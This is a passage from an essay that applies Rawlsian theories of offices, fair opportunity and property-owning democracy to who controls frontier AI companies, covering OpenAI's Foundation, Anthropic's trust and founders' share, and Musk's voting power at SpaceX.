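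OpenAI has divided this power more explicitly. An internal group of staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can overrule a decision to release. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, it may do so even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release, and directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. At least on paper, the power to stop a release is therefore separate from the power to approve one and independent of the chief executive.

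### OpenAI's Class N share

OpenAI also has Class N stock, which gives its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, control of the board. This differs from Anthropic's Class N stock, which carries a financial stake but almost no votes.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions on OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. These include the Foundation's sole power to appoint the company's directors, and its power to remove them (Delaware News, 2025). Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation keeps this control as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only its own board may decide to give up that control.

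The Foundation also owns ordinary stock, about 26 percent of the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that this equity was worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion. Because the Class N stock is separate, the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still control the board. Bracy (2026) warns investors about this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. She campaigns against the way OpenAI restructured, but the attorney general's memorandum supports her on this point.

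Such a sale would not necessarily improve matters. The people who appoint OpenAI's directors also stand to gain if the company's value rises, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors who sit on both boards not to be dazzled by the potential profits. A Foundation without equity would not face that temptation, but it would also bear no financial loss if it ran the company badly, which is the position that worried Berle and Means. Anthropic deliberately gave its trustees no financial stake, on the theory that disinterested people will guard the company's purpose better.

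In both companies, then, one can change who has the wealth without changing who has the power. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 percent is relevant to the objection that they are too rich, and one could ask whether the donations would benefit the least advantaged. But the pledge does not address the objection that seven people can outvote everyone else. Likewise, if the Foundation sold its stake, the distribution of wealth would change, but it would still be an open question whether the Foundation's power to appoint directors is just.

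The same separation is a problem for a property-owning democracy. A government could give every citizen an equal number of shares like Anthropic's Class N, which would spread the company's wealth widely but leave control where it was. So a legislature has to decide which incidents of ownership it wants to spread.

### Two mistakes to avoid

People often mistakenly infer control from the size of a stake. Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic's equity than the seven founders combined, Google by a small margin, but neither can vote on general matters. Anthropic's trust has no equity but elects most of the board. At OpenAI, Microsoft received about 27 percent in the 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation, but no power to appoint a director.

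A company without votes can still have power through its contracts, which a list of powers based only on shareholdings would miss. Zinner points out that several of Anthropic's shareholders are also its suppliers, and that their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones unlock payments, and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Broadcom, for example, supplies computing equipment, offers to help finance it, and bought about $1 billion of non-voting stock in November 2026. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

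The other mistake is to infer power from a job title. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Someone judging by titles beforehand would have placed the power with the board. Berle and Means's definition works better because it concerns who can actually choose the directors, whether by legal right or by pressure. But the episode does not prove that Altman controls OpenAI, because his return depended on support that staff and investors might not give again.

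Titles also hide differences between people who share them. Anthropic's seven directors share a title, but the trust can remove four of them, and the founders' votes decide whether the other three keep their seats. Five of the seven co-founders are not on the board, and their job titles don't show that each has an equal say over the Class F share.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has at least four positions that need separate entries. As chief executive, he directs the staff. As a director, he has one of seven votes on the board, and under the charter in force before the listing he could also break a tie. As a member of the founders' LLC, he is one of seven people who decide how to cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. As a stockholder, he has about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. If the board appointed a new chief executive, his authority over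 the staff would pass to the successor, but he would keep his shares.

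## Testing for an office: board seats, trustees and chief executives

If Amodei were replaced, the authority that passed to his successor would belong to an office, and whatever he kept would not. Rawls gave no test for telling the two apart, but he defined an institution as a public system of rules that sets out offices and positions, with their rights, duties and powers. Five marks of an office follow fairly naturally from that definition.

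1. **Powers attached to the role.** Whoever holds the post has the powers, and loses them on leaving.
2. **A vacancy that can be filled.** The post outlasts its holder, and somebody else can take it.
3. **Duties owed to others.** The holder must use the powers for a purpose or for other people, not simply as she likes.
4. **Removal by rule.** Known rules settle who can take the post away, and on what grounds.
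5. **Selection for fitness.** The people who fill the post look for somebody able to do the work.

A role is not an office if it has no powers attached or if nobody else could ever fill it. Duties, removal rules and selection for fitness are strong evidence that a role is an office, but a badly designed office may lack one of them.

A post should meet the fitness test for an office if its work calls for fitness, however the present holder got the job. If a post counted as an office only when people filled it on merit, a company could escape fair equality of opportunity by choosing its directors badly. In France before the Revolution, families bought judgeships and left them to their heirs. The sale of these posts was a scandal because they were still offices.

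### Directors

A directorship has all five marks. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of its Long-Term Benefit Trust describes the usual arrangement in American companies, in which stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for breaching their duties, and the board selects and oversees the chief executive.

A director's powers stay with the seat when the director leaves. Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and loops noted that his seat was still empty in early October. The trust kept its right to fill the seat, and the next director would have the same single vote. The four directors whom the trust elects owe the company the same duties as the other three, because a director's duties don't depend on who elected them.

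A board seat remains an office even if the rules for removing its holder change. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, so only about a third of the directors would come up for election in any year. Companies once favoured this design as a defence against hostile takeovers because it makes directors harder to replace.

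### Trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a less familiar kind of post. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, compare it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the board of a nonprofit hospital, whose members choose their own successors.

The trustees hold their powers as a body, so no trustee can use them alone. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can elect and remove directors, give advice and request information from the company. Anthropic may refuse a request in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the cost would be clearly unreasonable.

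The trustees fill vacancies on the trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled another empty seat in October. One of the five seats was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, according to Zinner.

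Most trusts exist for named beneficiaries, such as someone's children, but Anthropic's exists for a purpose. Its trustees must see that the company balances profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They describe no comparable right for the general public, although the trust is supposed to benefit humanity.

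Removal is the weakest mark of an office here. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and their fellow trustees decide on renewal. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows as the trust gains power. But an outsider could not easily check the details. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed for its offering, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed. Rawls's definition of an institution requires public rules, so keeping them secret is a defect even if they are good.

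A trusteeship is still an office. Its powers, duties and vacancies are all separate from the people who happen to serve.

### Chief executives

On paper, the chief executive's post is the clearest case, because the board appoints her and can dismiss her.

Founders complicate this, because a founder who runs the company may also hold the votes that decide who sits on its board. A Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk. A chief executive who can choose the directors holds an office and also a separate control right that protects him in it, because he can decide whether anyone uses the rules for removing him.

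Amodei has no such protection on his own, since the trust elects four of the seven directors who could dismiss him. Before the listing he could cast a tie-breaking vote on the board, but loops points out that he could not do so where he had a conflict of interest, so he presumably could not have used that vote to save his own job.

### The founders' company

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold their special voting share through a company called the Founder LLC. Membership of the LLC is harder to classify, though it resembles an office in some ways. Ya Libnan reports that a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and can be removed for "cause". The voting right also lapses when too few members remain.

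But when the founders' right lapses, the post itself disappears, unlike a retired judge's post, which stays vacant with its powers intact until the next judge takes over.

The founders can put this off. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the filing lets them name confidential, ranked successors, and in the Reuters account these successors count towards the minimum number of members. Only a person the founder has named can fill the founder's place, which is much like leaving property in a will.

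Most of the other marks of an office are missing. Delaware law generally lets stockholders vote as they please, although it imposes some duties on those who control a company. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*, calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but this description does not give anyone a right to hold them to that role.

The phrase also makes a claim about fitness, which no contest tested. Ben Mann helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, has been part of Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and now co-leads its experimental products team. The filing acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, but he is not part of the LLC. A spokesperson said that the description was still fair and that his role had not changed, but this doesn't explain how the company decided whom to include in the LLC.

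The founders' place is best understood as a property right with some of the conditions of an office. Fair equality of opportunity can still apply to it, because Rawls's second principle requires that inequalities of authority attach to positions open to all, and closing a position does not exempt it. If the founders cannot justify their votes as property, the arrangement is open to the objection that nobody else could compete for them.

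### What fair equality of opportunity requires

The principle can be put in terms of probability, with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(position | talent, willingness, class) = P(position | talent, willingness)

Once we know a person's talent and willingness, learning her class of origin should not change our estimate of her chance.

Openness to applicants is a much weaker standard than fair opportunity. Suppose the trustees advertised their vacant seat, read every application honestly, and asked only that candidates had led a large institution. The contest would be open to anyone, but it would still be unfair if able children from poor families rarely grew up to lead large institutions, because their disadvantage would have begun years before the advertisement. A company controls only the choice among candidates, and the state is responsible for most of what comes before it.

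The principle lets trustees insist on rare qualifications if the work needs them. It does not require a lottery or a board that mirrors the population.

The clause about willingness is a weakness in the formula. If poorer children learn early on that such posts are not for people like them, few will seek one, and the result will count as fair under the formula. A careful judge would treat a lack of ambition caused by an unequal upbringing as an effect of class.

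In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that fair opportunity matters for more than finding the best people. People shut out of a position could rightly complain even if they gained from the efforts of those who held it, because they would miss the self-realisation that comes from carrying out social duties with skill and devotion. He allowed an inequality of opportunity only if it improved the opportunities of the people who had fewest. To defend the founders' private choice of successors by this standard, someone would have to show that it gives more opportunities to those who now have fewest, not just that it makes everyone richer.

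### Why seven seats cannot show unfairness

A board of seven is so small that we learn almost nothing about a company by counting how many of its directors came from poor families.

Suppose candidates come from two groups of equal size, one from richer and one from poorer families, with the same spread of talent and ambition. In a fair process, each seat has an even chance of going to either group. In a biased process, each seat goes to the richer group 70 percent of the time, so its members have more than twice the chance of equally able people from the poorer group. If each choice is independent, the two processes give these results:

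| Seats held by the richer group | Fair process | Biased process |
|---|---|---|
| All 7 | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| 6 or more | 6.3% | 32.9% |
| 5 or more | 22.7% | 64.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 77.3% | 35.3% |

A judge learns little from finding that five of the seven directors come from richer families, since a fair process produces at least that many in nearly a quarter of cases. If she condemns only boards that a fair process would produce less than 5 percent of the time, all seven directors must come from richer families before she can act. She will then miss the biased process in 92 percent of cases. The biased process will also produce a balanced-looking board about a third of the time.

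The rule of thumb that a quarter of the people in any occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families is also a weak test for a small board. Even with no bias, a board of seven would have nobody from the poorest quarter about 13 percent of the time.

Bias would be easier to detect across more seats. With 140 seats, a fair process would give the richer group between 59 and 81 of them about 95 percent of the time, while the biased process would give it 98 on average. But there are only a few frontier developers, their seats seldom change hands, and the same circle of people may fill several of them. Companies also publish directors' careers but not their parents' incomes. A judge therefore has to look at the process itself, particularly who may be considered, who chooses, and by what criteria.

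The pool of candidates at these companies looks small. Anthropic's board found the first five trustees through a year-long search and interviews. One of them was Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it. The pool may simply be small because few people know enough about the risks of AI to do this work, but it would also look small if nobody had searched more widely.

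The people who choose trustees and directors belong to the same circle as the people they choose. Anthropic's sitting trustees elect new ones by majority vote. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, and must also notify the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic uses an exemption to include Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence. At OpenAI, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to a large extent they appoint themselves and one another.

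Anthropic's published criteria for trustees are mostly relevant to the work, and include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence against prevailing opinion, and the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, pointed to Stubbs's experience of leading large scientific collaborations. The first trustees included Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but by late October 2026 the four trustees were a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, an astrophysicist and Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

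OpenAI's criteria for choosing directors seem to follow its business plans. In July 2026 it put the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets this as preparation for a stock market listing. The more a company favors directors who have already run something large, the more its choices reproduce any unfairness in how those people got their earlier positions.

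### Objections to using the principle here

The philosopher Richard Arneson attacked the principle itself in *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999), particularly its priority over the difference principle. A government might have to choose between spending money on giving talented people from poor families an equal chance at the best posts and spending it on raising the living standards of the worst-off, many of whom have no talent that employers want. Rawls's ordering favours the talented, even if the worst-off lose a great deal. Arneson doubts that this is defensible, because Rawls himself held that people deserve their natural talents no more than they deserve rich parents. He also doubts that the rewards of fulfilling work are important enough to come before everything else people might want.

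This is a strong objection to strict priority. Rawls later wrote in *Justice as Fairness* that he was unsure, and that a weaker priority, or a weaker form of the principle, might be better. But the objection has much less force against opening up posts at an AI company, because advertising a trusteeship, publishing the criteria and interviewing people whom the trustees don't know would cost very little, and the worst-off would lose nothing.

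Arneson's view and Rawls's ordering conflict here only if a fair contest would lead to worse decisions, perhaps because the founders understand the technology and its dangers better than anyone who might replace them. In that case Arneson's view could support keeping the founders in place for the sake of the worst-off, and Rawls's ordering would not. Anyone who argues for keeping them on this ground needs evidence that outsiders would make worse decisions, and the founders' confidence in themselves is not good evidence.

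Other critics might accept the principle but say that it applies to people's prospects over a whole career, not to seven board seats. On this view, a person from a poor family who becomes a surgeon or a judge has had a fair chance in life even if she could never have joined Anthropic's board. This objection is partly right. Nobody has a right to a particular seat, and a handful of posts is too few to show how a society treats its classes.

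The principle should apply to how the top posts are filled, even though there are few of them, because they carry the most authority. A legislature could require every large developer to publish its criteria for these posts and consider outside candidates, as many governments do for public appointments. The company would still choose whom to appoint.

The strongest objection is that opening a post to everyone leaves its power unchanged. If a company chose its chief executive through a fair contest, and she could then release a dangerous model without anybody's consent, every able child in the country would have had the same chance to hold that power. Those who lost could not complain about the contest, but they could still complain about the power, as could people who never wanted the job. Fair equality of opportunity governs access to authority, so we need other principles to decide how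 much authority a post should have. Passing this test is necessary for an office to be just, but not sufficient.

### Powers on paper and in practice

An office can also carry less power than it appears to. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Legally, the dismissal was an ordinary use of the board's power over an office, and the directors named two interim chief executives within three days.

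More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, but he did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after an outside review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused his dismissal.

The board could take away the powers of Altman's office, but not the loyalty of the staff or the confidence of investors, which he could have brought with him to Microsoft. The office test therefore correctly separated what belonged to the post from what belonged to the person. But anyone who assumed that the powers of the post mattered most would have been misled by it.

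How far this applies to other boards is unclear. People still dispute what happened, and the directors explained themselves badly. A board with a specific and public reason, such as evidence that a model was dangerous, might have kept the support of enough staff.

The agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release and explicit authority to require changes to the company's safety procedures. A seat on this committee is an office with narrow powers and a clear purpose. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, which gives him some distance from the business.

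This power may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A halt leaves everyone in their job, so employees do not have to choose between their leader and the board. The power also rests on an agreement with a state official, which staff and investors cannot undo by threatening to leave.

The committee would still need the courage to act, and it would rely largely on assessments by the company's own staff to know that there was something to stop. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. She also told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish little.

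Powers can also go unused for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. After Kreps resigned in May, only three of those four seats were filled. The stockholders had also elected three directors, and Amodei could break a tie. The trust would not have a working majority on the board until it filled the vacant seat, which it still had not done in early October.

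## Testing for property: founder shares and major equity stakes

When a trustee leaves Anthropic's trust, her seat stays empty until the others fill it. Shares cannot fall vacant, because a shareholder who wants to leave sells them, and if she dies they go to her heirs, even if they know nothing about the company. Four questions help distinguish an office from property.

1. Can the holder sell the right or give it away?
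2. Can she leave it to her heirs?
3. May she use it for her own gain?
4. May she hold it without a duty to use it for other people?

An honest judge would answer no to all four questions about her post, while the owner of a bicycle would answer yes to all four. Many rights in a company fall somewhere in between.

The last question is whether the holder must serve others, as a director or a trustee must. Having some duties isn't enough, because every owner has some. Honoré's list of the incidents of ownership includes a duty not to use a thing in harmful ways. The owner of a car mustn't run people over, but she doesn't have to drive her neighbours to work.

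If the answer to all four questions is yes, the law treats the right as property. Whether justice requires the law to do so depends on whether the right is to personal property or to part of the means of production.

### Why owning a company is not a basic right

Layman (2016), in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty*, explains how Rawls decided which liberties are basic. They are the ones people need to develop two moral powers adequately: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. To test a liberty, we imagine someone who does not yet know what kind of life she will want, and ask whether she would give up any of that liberty for other gains. She would not trade away religious freedom, since she might turn out to be devout.

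By the same test, Rawls thought she would insist on a right to personal property but not on a right to own means of production. On Layman's reading, means of production include financial instruments as well as firms, so the right would not cover a pensioner's few shares or a founder's multibillion-dollar stake.

This does not let a government seize the pensioner's savings at will. Rawls held that people are entitled to what they gain under just rules, and the rule of law protects them while those rules stand. She lacks only a claim that the rules had to allow that kind of investment. The same is true of a founder whose shares carry extra votes.

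A controlling vote in a frontier developer is easy to classify, unlike a plumber's van, which is both a tool of production and the basis of his independence. Nobody needs a controlling vote to live independently, and its main use is to direct thousands of workers and assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Rawls also left out a right of all citizens to share in the control of productive assets. A critic of founder control therefore cannot argue that every citizen has a basic right to a say in how SpaceX is run, just as its founder, Elon Musk, cannot claim a basic right to his votes. Both have to argue about which rules a just legislature would choose.

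### Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models. It listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of stock. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares, nearly all of which belong to Musk, have ten votes each. Both classes have the same claim to dividends and to the company's assets if it closes, so the extra votes give Class B holders more control without a larger financial claim per share.

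According to the filing, Musk would hold 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering, or 82.3 percent if the banks used their option to buy extra shares. They used it in full, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). According to 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later filing, he held about 6.42 billion shares on 30 June, or 48.4 percent of the company, with more than 85 percent of the votes.

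That holding includes 350 million shares under options he had not yet exercised. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares on 15 October. If Musk still had his June holding, excluding the options, he had about 45 percent of the stock and 86 percent of the votes. His percentage of the votes has probably risen because other people sold Class B shares. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so each of those sales raises Musk's percentage of the remaining ten-vote shares.

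Musk's shares pass all four parts of the property test, but the extra votes attached to them are a less ordinary kind of property. He cannot sell the votes to a stranger, because they disappear on sale, but he can pass them to family members and, for estate planning, to certain trusts. In this respect they resemble a hereditary title, which stays in the family and is never sold.

The charter also leaves Musk a good deal of room for private gain. SpaceX gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to its directors, so a director may take one for himself or another of his companies unless it reaches him expressly and solely through his work for SpaceX.

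He still has legal duties to the company, but few people could enforce them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objects to a rule that only holders of at least 3 percent may sue on the company's behalf in its letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). At the offering price of $135, 3 percent of the shares outstanding in October would cost about $55 billion.

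Musk can vote shares that he has not yet earned, so nobody can defend those votes as a reward for work already done. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion Class B shares, which become fully his only if the company reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Another 302 million depend partly on data centres beyond Earth. Together these shares carried about 21 percent of all the votes in October. He would have had more than four fifths of the votes without them, so they do not decide who controls the company.

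He could also sell most of his stock without losing control. Using the October totals, and supposing that he sold his Class A shares first and nobody else converted any Class B, he would keep a majority of the votes as long as

10*b* > 1.15 billion + (13.47 billion − *b*),

where *b* is the number of Class B shares he kept. On the right are the votes of the other Class B holders, followed by one vote for each remaining share. The answer is about 1.33 billion shares, just under 10 percent of the company.

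Musk needs even less than that. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51 percent of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Other people hold about 115 million Class B shares. If they keep them, Musk could choose most of the board, and so control SpaceX by Berle and Means's definition, with slightly more than 115 million Class B shares of his own, less than 1 percent of the company's stock.

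This property right also protects an office. Only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so in practice he would have to vote for his own dismissal. His voting rights also help him extend his control to other companies, because SpaceX can pay for acquisitions with new one-vote shares. 金融界 reports that the $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than one percentage point. SpaceX has also been considering a combination with his car company, Tesla.

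The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end some shares' extra votes within seven years unless each class of shareholders agreed to extend them. SpaceX's filing set no time limit on the extra votes. In commentary summarised by the National Law Review, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that even investors who admire Musk should be troubled by a structure that frees him from all constraint.

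A Rawlsian can share these complaints and still think the investors' remedy is not enough. One share, one vote is a rule of fairness among people who have money to invest. It would take votes from Musk and give more influence to pension funds and banks, but citizens who own no shares would still have no say.

### Meta, Alphabet and the outside investors

*Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) called Meta perhaps the most extreme example of founder control, because Mark Zuckerberg is its controlling shareholder, chairman and chief executive. He has about three fifths of the votes, helped by shares that carry ten votes each. Musk has the same three roles at SpaceX and a larger majority of the votes.

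Alphabet, which owns Google, shows more clearly that founder control is not an office. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their posts as chief executive and president in 2019. Sundar Pichai took over running the company, but their votes did not pass to him with the job. The founders kept their ten-vote shares, which together carry a little over half the votes.

The big outside investors, Microsoft at OpenAI and Amazon and Google at Anthropic, have the opposite combination of rights, with large stakes but little or no formal control. As the table shows, their stakes are easier to classify than the founders' votes.

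| Right | Can the holder sell it? | Can it pass to heirs or successors? | May the holder use it for private gain? | Is the holder free of duties to serve others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic | Yes | Yes, it stays with Amazon when managers change | Yes | Yes |
| Musk's extra votes at SpaceX | No, they end on sale | Yes, to family and certain trusts | Largely | Largely |
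| A director's seat | No | No | No, apart from pay | No |

A non-voting stake is plainly property, but the basic right to personal property doesn't cover it. For purposes of justice, it therefore counts mainly as a form of wealth. The test is whether the tax and company laws that allow such large holdings work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, compared with laws that would spread them more widely. Amazon, for example, need not have got its stake in an open contest.

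Someone still has to manage a passive stake. Google decides whether to sell its Anthropic shares and what to do with the money, and Page and Brin can outvote everyone else at Google's parent company. A judgement about the stake is therefore incomplete unless it also considers who controls Google.

### What a property-owning democracy requires

O'Neill explains why Rawls thought it is not enough to tax fortunes like these and give the money to the poor, though that would be simpler than spreading ownership. If a small elite made every decision about investment and production, the government could tax and transfer until everyone had the same income, and the elite would still decide what jobs exist and what they are like. People who lived on the transfers might also come to see themselves as dependants and lose some self-respect.

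The difference principle covers authority and the social conditions for self-respect as well as income. O'Neill concludes that a just society has to spread control over productive assets before market exchange, because it cannot redistribute power afterwards as it can money. This applies well to AI developers, since they help to decide which kinds of work people will still do. Paying a worker after a model replaces her, however generously, gives her no say in the decision to replace her.

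In a property-owning democracy, citizens would control substantial and broadly equal amounts of capital. O'Neill thinks the case for this rests on the difference principle and is much weaker if it rests on fair equality of opportunity. Samuel Freeman disagrees because he thinks fair opportunity requires people of every income class to have a real, continuing chance to control capital. O'Neill replies that Rawls's principle of fair opportunity concerns a person's chance of reaching a position, regardless of family background, and not the powers she has if she ends up in a different one. On that reading, fair opportunity alone would allow one person to have 86 percent of the votes at SpaceX, if equally able and willing children of all classes had the same chance of reaching that position.

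O'Neill's reading fits Rawls's wording better. In practice it puts more weight on the difference principle, and so on evidence about how founder control affects the worst-off. Defenders of founder control might point to cheaper services or faster medical research, but they would need to show that these depend on the founder's extra votes. Alphabet and Meta have grown enormously under founder control, but so have companies without it.

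Inheritance taxes, another part of a property-owning democracy, might not stop control of a company from passing to a founder's heirs. Suppose that Musk died with his present holding, that a tax took 75 percent of it, and that his heirs paid by selling shares. They would have about 1.5 billion Class B shares left, with 54 percent of the votes. The family would lose most of the fortune but still control the company. To prevent this, a legislature would have to end the extra votes attached to Class B shares when the founder dies.

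Liberal socialism would address the problem by putting the company in public ownership. Rawls wrote that liberal socialism would spread the means of production more or less evenly, so O'Neill suspects that it might differ from some kinds of property-owning democracy only in the formal terms of ownership.

The formal terms of ownership could matter a great deal for a frontier developer. If each citizen owns a personal stake, some will sell, and ownership will gradually concentrate unless the state keeps redistributing it. A stake that the public owns in common avoids this, but somebody has to manage it for everyone. Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership if the state is not under democratic control.

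O'Neill treats the welfare state and property-owning democracy as points on a continuum, with policies that governments can adopt separately. A country could therefore limit founders' voting power while leaving most of its economy as it is.

### A public stake compared with a cancelled vote

Suppose a developer is worth one trillion dollars. Its founders own 10 percent of the ordinary stock and a special share, rather like the one at Anthropic, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes and no claim on profits. The ordinary shares carry the other 49.9 percent, so the founders have about 55 percent of the votes.

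Suppose the government takes 5 percent of the stock for the public as nonvoting shares, drawn proportionally from all the ordinary shareholders. The stake is worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of the 340 million residents of the United States. Now suppose another government leaves the stock alone and cancels the special share.

| | Before | Public gets 5% without votes | Special share cancelled |
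|---|---|---|---|
| Value of stake per resident | $0 | $147 | $0 |
| Founders' stock | $100 billion | $95 billion | $100 billion |
| Founders' votes | 55% | 55% | 10% |

The public stake spreads a little wealth but shifts no votes. Cancelling the special share would shift a majority of the votes without giving anyone money, though the share price might change when investors heard the news.

Neither policy is enough for a property-owning democracy. The $147 is welcome but small, and would rise only to $588 each if the government gave all the money to the poorest quarter. O'Neill mentions a scheme by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott that would give every young adult a single grant of $80,000. About four million Americans reach adulthood each year, so one year's grants would cost around $320 billion, more than six times the value of the stake.

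Cancelling the special share gives its power to the other shareholders in proportion to their wealth. They might use it to demand higher profits and less spending on safety. To give ordinary citizens some control, a legislature would need to both cancel the extra votes and give voting shares to the public.

SpaceX shows why the combination matters. If the public owned 5 percent of the company in Class A shares, it would have about 1.1 percent of the votes. Even if it owned every Class A share not owned by Musk, it would have 54 percent of the company but 12 percent of the votes. Giving every share one vote would reduce Musk's share of the votes from about 86 to 45 percent. He might still win most of the time, since many small shareholders never vote. The legislature would also have to end the separate right of Class B holders to elect most of the board.

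Cancelling the extra votes could also be unfair. Founders and investors planned under rules that allowed those votes, and if the rules were just, Rawls would say that people have claims under them. A legislature could meet this objection by applying a new rule only to future listings, or by giving notice. The seven-year limit that the investors' council wants would be one way to do so. If the old rules were unjust, the founders' claim is weaker, but a sudden change can still harm people who relied on those rules in good faith.

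### Proposals for public ownership

The same two measures, money and votes, apply to any plan for Americans to own part of the AI industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed such a plan in 2021. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and a national fund would distribute cash and shares to every adult citizen. If a company issued new stock to pay the tax and nobody sold any of it, citizens would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years. This would spread wealth, but if SpaceX paid in Class A shares, the citizens' 22 percent would carry about 6 percent of the votes.

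Public ownership does not necessarily weaken managers. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most matters. Such a stake may be a sensible investment, since it gives taxpayers a share of any profit. But it does not spread control, because it adds the government's votes to those of the people already in charge.

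Furendal discusses more ambitious arrangements, including AI services that the state provides at a fixed price, worker cooperatives, seats for civic groups on company boards, and nationalisation. In one arrangement, companies would pay part of their profits in shares into a Citizens' Fund under democratic control. He thinks this has a political advantage over taxes. Many people see redistribution as taking what others have earned, but a citizen who receives a dividend from the fund is collecting income from something she owns. Owning the fund also answers O'Neill's worry about self-respect, at least if citizens have some say over it.

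One of Furendal's arguments for collective ownership starts from training data. AI models learn from the writing, pictures and conversations of millions of people, and any one person's contribution is worth almost nothing alone. He therefore proposes treating the data as a commons, like shared land, that companies have enclosed for private profit. People who lose access to a commons deserve compensation, as Thomas Paine argued about land in the 1790s.

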